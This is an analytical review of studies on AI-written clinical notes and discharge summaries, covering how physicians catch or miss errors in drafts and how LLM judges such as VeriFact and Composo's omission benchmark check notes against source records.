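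The way doctors correct a draft can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch, by editing a model's draft themselves, or by telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the team saw occasional errors and signs of automation bias. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing but introduced new errors. A doctor who asks for one change receives a new text and may check only the part that was supposed to change.

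### Six physicians and fifty cases in Seoul

Doctors who edit machine-written drafts can leave errors in them and still produce better notes than they would write unaided. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested this at a large teaching hospital in Seoul. They adapted a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to write emergency discharge notes from the hospital's records. Six emergency physicians then wrote notes for the same 50 past cases twice. In the first session, they wrote without a draft. After an hour's break, they edited drafts written by the model, with the cases in a different order.

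Three other emergency physicians scored the handwritten notes, the untouched drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| Quality | Written by hand | Untouched draft | Draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

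The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on all four qualities and took a median of 32 seconds instead of 69.5. They were more concise than the unedited drafts but scored lower for completeness and correctness. The physicians seem to have spent much of their effort on shortening the drafts, which may explain the lower completeness scores.

The fall in correctness is harder to explain, since review is supposed to raise it. The fall was only 0.07 points, and the raters' scores were less consistent for correctness than for the other qualities (an intraclass correlation of 0.39, against 0.55 to 0.62). The raters also saw each untouched draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited and untouched drafts no longer differed in correctness. The edited drafts'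 advantage over handwritten notes also shrank, and only the difference in usefulness remained statistically significant.

The team found only one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. With a single error and six physicians, the true catch rate for errors like it could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The physicians had also written their own note on the same patient earlier that day, which few doctors do before they review a draft.

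The team also found six omissions, but physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 handwritten notes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were of low importance. They may be right about most of them, though doctors also forget things that matter, and 15 of the notes did include the item. The comparison shows what doctors leave out of their own notes, but not whether they would notice the same omission in a draft.

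The drafts also influenced how the physicians wrote. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, each physician's edited notes scored an average of 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes that physician had written by hand. One physician's edited notes were slightly closer to their own earlier versions. Staying close to a good draft is sensible, but the same habit would also preserve a draft's errors. In a survey afterwards, the six physicians praised the tool's consistency and the time it saved, and expressed moderate concern about patient safety.

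Some of the 37 seconds saved with the drafts may reflect familiarity with the patients, because all the physicians wrote by hand first and then saw the same cases again with the drafts. Having half of them start with the drafts would have separated the effect of familiarity from the effect of the drafts.

### Would you sign this?

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London asked doctors whether they would sign a machine-written summary. For an early evaluation, four resident physicians chose 52 hospital stays of patients they had helped to look after. GPT-4 used the notes from each stay to write the two main free-text sections of the discharge summary, the clinical summary and the plan. The team developed its prompt on 43 of the stays and kept nine for a final test.

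Of the nine test summaries, the physicians would have signed three as they stood and five after minor changes, and they refused one. They judged the clinical summary inaccurate in two of the nine, so at least one reviewer would have signed a summary despite finding an inaccuracy in it, perhaps after correcting it. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be between 2% and 43%.

Refusals fell from 47% to 18% during development, but between those two rounds the team had added "yes, with minor changes" to the possible answers. The new option, rather than a better prompt, could account for the whole drop, because plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%. The residents had also helped design the prompt, which gave them some stake in the outcome.

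A larger and much stronger study followed in November, when JAMA Network Open published *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,294 stays at five London hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries for 645 stays, and the other 649 kept the summaries their own clinicians had written at the time (Yesil, 2026, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*). Imperial College London reports that twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing who or what had written each one. The doctors could check the summaries against the full electronic record.

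| Judgment | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor changes or none | 92% | 70% |
| Potential harm of 3 or more from missing or incorrect information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Potential harm of 3 or more from the plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The researchers set out to show only that the AI summaries were not unacceptably worse, but the summaries far exceeded that standard. They also did better on accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity, by 19 to 29 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

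This is good evidence that a model can give a doctor a better starting point than the documents now leaving the hospital. Doctors evidently let many faults through in their own writing too. All 649 clinician-written summaries came from doctors with access to the patient's record, but colleagues would have required more than minor changes to about 195 of them before signing.

If reviewers approved 92% of the AI summaries and gave 26.2% a high score for harm, then at least 18 in every 100 received both verdicts. The minor changes that the reviewers had in mind might have removed the danger, but the study ended before anyone made them, so it can't show whether a doctor at the end of a shift would have found and corrected the errors. Imperial warns that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information and need review.

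The reviewers' whole task was also to assess the document, whereas a doctor on a ward wants to finish it. Half the patients had stayed three days or less, which keeps the record short and the summary fairly easy to check. Stays in the earlier evaluation had averaged 15 days.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared an AI summary with a physician's for each of 292 stays at a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians, who weren't told who or what had written each summary, scored the AI versions lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and about the same for correctness. The two clinicians reviewing each case both trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. They rejected 3.1% of the AI summaries outright.

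Reviewers accepted 92% of the AI summaries in London and 85% in the Netherlands, compared with 70% and 95.5% of the doctors' own summaries. The reviewers were asked different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the contrast between the two results seems to come mainly from the doctors' summaries. A hospital with poor discharge summaries has more to gain from AI drafts than one whose doctors already write good ones.

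### Edits as a measure of errors

Edit counts, which a hospital can collect automatically, can be a badly misleading measure of quality. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised accounts of 100 general medicine admissions until they approached a set standard. They changed less of the AI text (31.5%) than of the text physicians had written (44.8%). The AI accounts were also at least as complete, concise and cohesive, but they contained more fabrications. Deleting an invented diagnosis changes only a few words, so it can add less to the edit count than tidying a rambling paragraph.

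Many edits have nothing to do with errors. In the children's trial, clinicians edited 48 drafts. The 24 corrections to additions and abbreviations can have affected at most 24 of these, so at least half of the edited drafts were changed only for other reasons. A manager who saw only that doctors had edited 83% of drafts would conclude that they were reading carefully, and would not know about the 16 wrong expansions of abbreviations. Among the ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study, one of the main kinds of edit was adapting a generic answer to local practice and the patient's expectations.

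Other edits do improve accuracy in a way that counting edits can't show. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes and found that clinicians added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Adding the single word "suspected" to a diagnosis may be the most important correction in the note. But the comparison covered only passages that clinicians had replaced, so it doesn't show how many overconfident sentences they left unchanged.

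Unchanged text is just as hard to interpret. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark that rates clinical AI by how much effort it saves, acknowledges that "acceptance is not correctness". The drafts it rates draw on the signed note from the previous visit, so some of the text that clinicians keep is carried over from that note, and they don't always read it. An error that a clinician has already signed can therefore reappear in the next draft. The measure also covers only clinicians who kept using the system, which probably excludes many who found its drafts poor.

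Researchers can instead ask doctors about the errors they noticed. In the randomised trial of two AI scribes by Lukac and colleagues (2025), physicians reported finding clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", which is evidence that these errors occur in real visits and that doctors catch some of them. In Stanford's pilot of overnight discharge drafts, physicians reported made-up content in only 2% of drafts, according to epocrates. Each statement in those drafts linked to the note it came from, which makes checking quicker. Both reports leave out any errors the doctors missed.

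Measuring which errors doctors miss requires the draft, the signed note and the source. A reviewer checks whether each statement, as it appears in the draft and in the signed note, agrees with the source.

| Does the draft agree with the source? | Does the signed note? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The clinician caught the error |
| No | No | The error survived, perhaps in new words |
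| Yes | Yes | Any edit was a matter of style |
| Yes | No | The clinician may have introduced an error |

For omissions, the reviewer starts from the source, finds relevant facts missing from the draft, and checks whether they were added to the signed note. The catch rate is the number of errors corrected divided by the number in the drafts. In the children's trial, it was 24 out of 44 for the two kinds of error combined.

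Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist, but that comparison alone would miss them, because an error nobody changed is identical in both documents. Finding it requires checking the note against the source, which a hospital can't do if it deletes its recordings once the note is signed.

The last row of the table needs care, because an addition may be true even if the source doesn't support it. Many of the items missing from Stanford's drafts concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes. A reviewer who saw only the notes the model had seen would wrongly mark a physician's additions of these items as unsupported.

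The catch rate also depends on who lists the errors. If they miss the same wrong expansions as the doctor who signed, those errors aren't counted and the doctor looks more vigilant than they were. Planted errors avoid this problem, though they may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. A hospital could plant a few in drafts in a training system and compare its doctors' catch rate with an audit of real notes. Experts would have to spend many hours reading for the audit, which is partly why software that checks drafts before anyone signs them is appealing.

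## Software that checks notes in place of clinicians

Checking software usually relies on an LLM judge, a language model that rates or checks a document in place of a human expert. For example, Composo's audit used a panel of LLM judges to filter its suspected errors. LLM judges are fairly good at detecting statements that conflict with the source, but much worse at detecting omissions.

### Splitting a summary into statements

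In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at Stanford that checks a text about a patient against the patient's chart. They tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the database that supplied real charts for Synthetic Hospital. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one that a doctor wrote for the discharge summary and one that Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote from the notes in the chart.

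VeriFact splits an account into short statements that each make one claim. It splits the notes in the chart in the same way, to create a searchable store of facts. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 facts with similar wording or meaning, along with the date and type of the note they came from. Llama then compares the statement with those facts, picks one of three labels and gives a reason:

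- "Supported" means that the chart fully backs the statement.
- "Not Supported" means that the chart contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- "Not Addressed" means that the chart has nothing on the subject. The writer may have invented the statement, or may have known something that nobody recorded.

One of Llama's summaries describes a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. One statement taken from it is "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock". VeriFact retrieved facts including two from nursing notes that staff put in the breathing tube for a procedure, and another that they removed it shortly after he returned to intensive care. It labelled the statement "Not Supported". The man had septic shock and a breathing tube, so only "due to" is wrong, but it makes him sound sicker than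 he was.

The original sentence also mentioned drugs to raise his blood pressure, so a single label would have had to cover both a true claim and a false one. But splitting a sentence can also introduce errors. One sentence listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out. Llama extracted from it the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye, which no doctor would use that test to look for.

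VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 statements about this man "Supported", two "Not Supported" and one "Not Addressed". The second "Not Supported" statement was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's stated reason was that the retrieved facts didn't mention it, so the label should have been "Not Addressed". VeriFact often made this kind of mistake.

A true statement can also look unsupported if the search misses the passage that supports it. VeriFact agreed with clinicians more often when it retrieved more facts, and agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the team's hardware could handle.

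### What 93.2% agreement measures

To create reference labels, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, taking about two and a half minutes per label, and the majority decided. If all three chose different labels, two more clinicians read the statement, and another helped settle any remaining disagreement.

Pairs of clinicians gave the same label to 88.5% of the single claims from Llama's summaries and 84.7% of the whole sentences. VeriFact at its best matched the reference labels for 88.8% of the claims and 92.7% of the sentences. In the final version of the paper, published in NEJM AI in December 2025, VeriFact reached 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), which compares this with 88.5% between clinicians.

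The comparison favors VeriFact because the 88.5% measures how often one clinician agreed with another, while the 93.2% measures how often VeriFact agreed with a panel's decision. A panel's decision is easier to match because the majority cancels out individual errors. If pairs of clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims, then all three agree on about 83%, and two outvote the third on nearly all the rest, so each clinician sides with the majority about 94% of the time. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%. These figures slightly favor the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counted toward the majority. Even so, they suggest that VeriFact was about as good as a typical clinician on sentences and perhaps somewhat worse on single claims.

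Because most of the statements are true, a program that labeled every one "Supported" would also score well. It would have matched 27 of VeriFact's own 30 labels for the man with the infected bile duct. One of the best-performing versions never used "Not Addressed" for a sentence from Llama's summaries, although that label naturally fits invented claims.

The three clinicians seldom agreed that a statement was "Not Supported". At least one of them gave 3,402 statements this label, but the published agreement figures imply that all three gave it to fewer than one in ten of these. Their labels are therefore least reliable as a reference for the statements that a checker most needs to get right.

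Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The data include 13,070 statements, labels from 27 clinicians in all, and the output of 54 versions of the system. If 93.2% is the best score among the 54, it is probably a little high, because the team could pick the best version only after seeing the scores.

VeriFact did worse on doctors' own summaries. It matched the reference for only about 79% of statements, even after the team merged the two unfavourable labels. The doctors had drawn on ward notes and bedside conversations that MIMIC-III doesn't contain. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a clinician edits a draft, because the software would flag details that the clinician adds from memory. VeriFact also treats the chart as true, even where the chart is wrong.

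VeriFact cannot detect omissions, so leaving information out did not affect Llama's score. Llama's summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the doctors'.

### Notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published by the Composo team in August 2026, tests whether LLM judges notice a missing fact. The team needed notes in which a known fact was certainly absent. Clinician-written notes from public collections were an unsuitable starting point because models that compared 98 of them with their transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

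The team had models list the facts that each transcript established, repair the note to include them, and then delete one of those facts. Deletion was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, usually because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact version and a flawed one. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

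Eight simple software judges read each note with its transcript. They scored the flawed note below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

A hospital has no intact version of a note to compare with, so a judge has to decide from one note. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changing the instructions helped little. Telling a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of complete notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%, so the change mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds.

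Some of this weakness arises because the judges had to answer without reasoning first, a setting the team chose to reflect companies' budgets. When allowed to reason, one judge ordered 67% of the omission pairs correctly on a subset of the benchmark, up from 57%. A Google Gemini judge that cannot run without reasoning flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and at most 4% of complete ones. But reasoning also made judges better at finding added text, so they remained much worse at finding omissions than additions.

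### Starting from the source

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note leaves this out. A software judge that checks each sentence of the note against the transcript will find them all supported and miss the omission. Asking the judge whether anything is missing helps little, because it still has to pick out the allergy without being told to look for it.

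A judge that starts from the transcript will come across the clindamycin allergy and can list it, then check whether the note records it. Asgari's doctors looked for omissions in the same way.

Composo built a system that follows this procedure. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step discards weak entries and grades the rest by seriousness. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. Averaging the results across all facts worked much worse, because a consultation yields about 38 facts and one omission barely changes the average. For the same reason, a note with a dangerous error can still get a high PDQI-9 total.

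The team also tried a program that rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. It produced a single prompt that follows much the same procedure of listing the facts and then checking them. When the model was allowed to reason, this prompt flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones, for about five cents a note. Unlike the longer system, which names the missing fact, the prompt returns only a score, so a doctor has to reread the whole flagged note.

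Even the prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes, and 41% of those with a critical omission. When a fact missing from one part of a note still appeared in another, the prompt caught four of the 57 cases and the longer system caught none.

Someone also has to decide which facts belong on the list. A crude version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't include them all. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because even a good note leaves things out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), also from Stanford, has clinicians name the key facts for a summary, and a "jury" of several models then votes on whether the summary includes each one. This uses the clinicians where judgment matters most, though presumably someone has to write a new list for every patient.

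Clinicians had a smaller part in Composo's study, in which a physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes. Ten were notes on which the longer system and an ordinary judge had reached opposite conclusions. The physician agreed with the longer system on all ten, without knowing which system had reached which conclusion. The physician also graded ten of the facts that had triggered the longer system's flags. All ten mattered clinically, but the physician rated only one as critical at first, and six after seeing more of the context. Only a missing critical fact triggers a flag, so a hospital that graded facts more strictly would get fewer flags and miss more omissions.

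No clinicians searched the benchmark's notes for omissions, so nobody knows whether they would do better than the software. The team points to an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in replies to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as for other errors. That was a different task, but it suggests that people, unlike the software judges, are no worse at catching omissions than other errors, though they miss many of both.

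The settings that worked on the benchmark failed on real notes. The prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10. In Composo's audit, that rule would have flagged 44% of the notes in which the audit's panel had found no error. A hospital would have to reset the threshold using some of its own notes that people had already checked.

### Judges that imitate clinicians' ratings

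A judge can also rate a whole document, as clinicians do with the PDQI-9. The PDSQI-9 (Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument) is a similar scale for summaries of patients' charts, covering nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini used this scale to rate summaries that clinicians had also rated. The intraclass correlation between the model and the clinicians was 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between their scores was zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary and the physicians about ten minutes.

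An intraclass correlation of 0.818 is a strong result, considering how little pairs of human raters agreed in some of the PDQI-9 studies. But rare, serious mistakes barely lower this statistic. Suppose clinicians score 100 summaries, giving each score from 1 to 5 to 20 of them. A judge that gives a 5 to two of the 20 summaries the clinicians scored 1, and matches the clinicians on all the others, still has an intraclass correlation of about 0.92.

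A median difference of zero is no more reassuring, because a model can reach it by overrating some summaries and underrating just as many others. Neither figure shows whether the model found the same errors as the clinicians or only rated the writing similarly.

The model's ratings also depended on how the researchers prompted it. Showing GPT-4o and some other models a few worked examples made their ratings worse.

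### Realism without human readers

Croxford's team at least had clinicians' scores to compare with. Some developers of synthetic records use a judge with no human scores at all.

Ren, Belkadi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic4Health*, made synthetic letters by blanking out some words in 204 real hospital letters and having a small language model fill the gaps. In one example, a fall from a ladder became a fall on the stairs at home. They acknowledge that human evaluation is the most reliable, but cost and availability limited its use, so they prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a clinical expert and score each letter from 0 to 1.

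| Letters | Clinical soundness | Narrative coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 0.664 |
| With words blanked out | 0.611 | 0.418 |
| With the blanks filled by the model | 0.604 | 0.460 |

The original letters describe real care, yet they averaged only 0.766 for soundness. GPT-3.5 may have marked them down for real faults, or for their abbreviations and the gaps where names had been removed. Having a few clinicians score the same letters could have shown which explanation was right.

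The letters with blanks scored slightly higher for soundness than the finished ones. Perhaps the small model's poor wording cancelled out the benefit of filling the blanks, or perhaps GPT-3.5 wasn't sensitive to the difference. Ren and colleagues note that the small model sometimes produces false content, but they still take the scores as a sign that synthetic letters could replace real ones. The scores are weak evidence for that, because GPT-3.5 may not be able to tell filled blanks from empty ones.

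Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, made more modest claims for SPARCLING, their system for writing German discharge letters. The letters are for testing software that removes names and other identifying details, so clinical correctness was explicitly not a goal. A single model rated all 1,019 letters from 1 to 5 on six aspects of realism, such as structure and the order of events. The averages ranged from 2.08 to 3.42, compared with 3.24 to 4.29 for German letters handcrafted by medical experts and 4.43 to 4.98 for real American summaries from MIMIC-IV.

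The scores fell steadily as the team deliberately made its letters stranger, so the judge was responding to something relevant. Lehmann and Werthebach at one point call the experts' letters "real German letters", but these are synthetic too. Without genuine German letters in the comparison, nobody can tell whether the American summaries scored highest because they were real or because of their language or format.

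The letters that Ren's team started from also came from MIMIC-IV, so both judges scored real records from the same database. One gave them 0.766 out of 1, and the other gave them nearly full marks. The judges used different models, scales and questions, and neither set of scores means much until clinicians have rated some of the same letters.

### Checking the judge against clinicians

Comparing software with clinicians is partly circular, because it makes the clinicians' verdict correct by definition. The software loses a point if it finds an error that the panel missed, and gains one if it misses the same error. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. Closely matching a majority vote is some evidence of skill, because the vote removes careless slips such as overlooking a page, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most clinicians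 share.

Low agreement between reviewers may also mean they lack a common rule. When two models graded the seriousness of facts for Composo's benchmark without a written guide, their kappa was 0.18. With a guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts. A guide makes verdicts more consistent, but someone still has to decide whether its rules are good.

Planted errors can avoid this circularity, but Composo's benchmark does so only partly. Models drew up its lists of facts and verified the deletions, and the system that did well on it uses a similar procedure and some of the same models. The team replies that its method for listing facts recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had noted down for consultations they wrote themselves. The crude system with 62 facts per consultation used its own prompts, and it was also about as good at telling incomplete notes from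 complete ones when it had both versions. That makes it less likely that the result is an artefact, though omissions chosen by clinicians would be more convincing.

### Reading every note

The best argument for these tools is that nobody can read everything. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as "prohibitively slow and expensive" for routine checks, and clinicians spent 1,618 hours on VeriFact's 100 patients. Software can apply the same test to every draft. Even a biased judge can show that a scribe got worse after an update, provided the bias stays the same. A tool like VeriFact also shows the passages behind each label, so a doctor can see within seconds that staff put in the breathing tube for a procedure.

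Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts a day and 150 of them lack something important, about the rate in Composo's audit. If Composo's single prompt did as well there as on the benchmark, it would flag about 55 of the 150 incomplete drafts and about 53 of the 850 complete ones, at a cost of $46. A clinician would then read 108 drafts, about half of them complete, and 95 incomplete drafts would not be flagged. A clinician who read 108 drafts chosen at random, and missed nothing, would find only about 16 incomplete ones. The software therefore makes the extra reading over three times as productive, as long as the doctors who sign the other 892 drafts don't read them less carefully because they weren't flagged.
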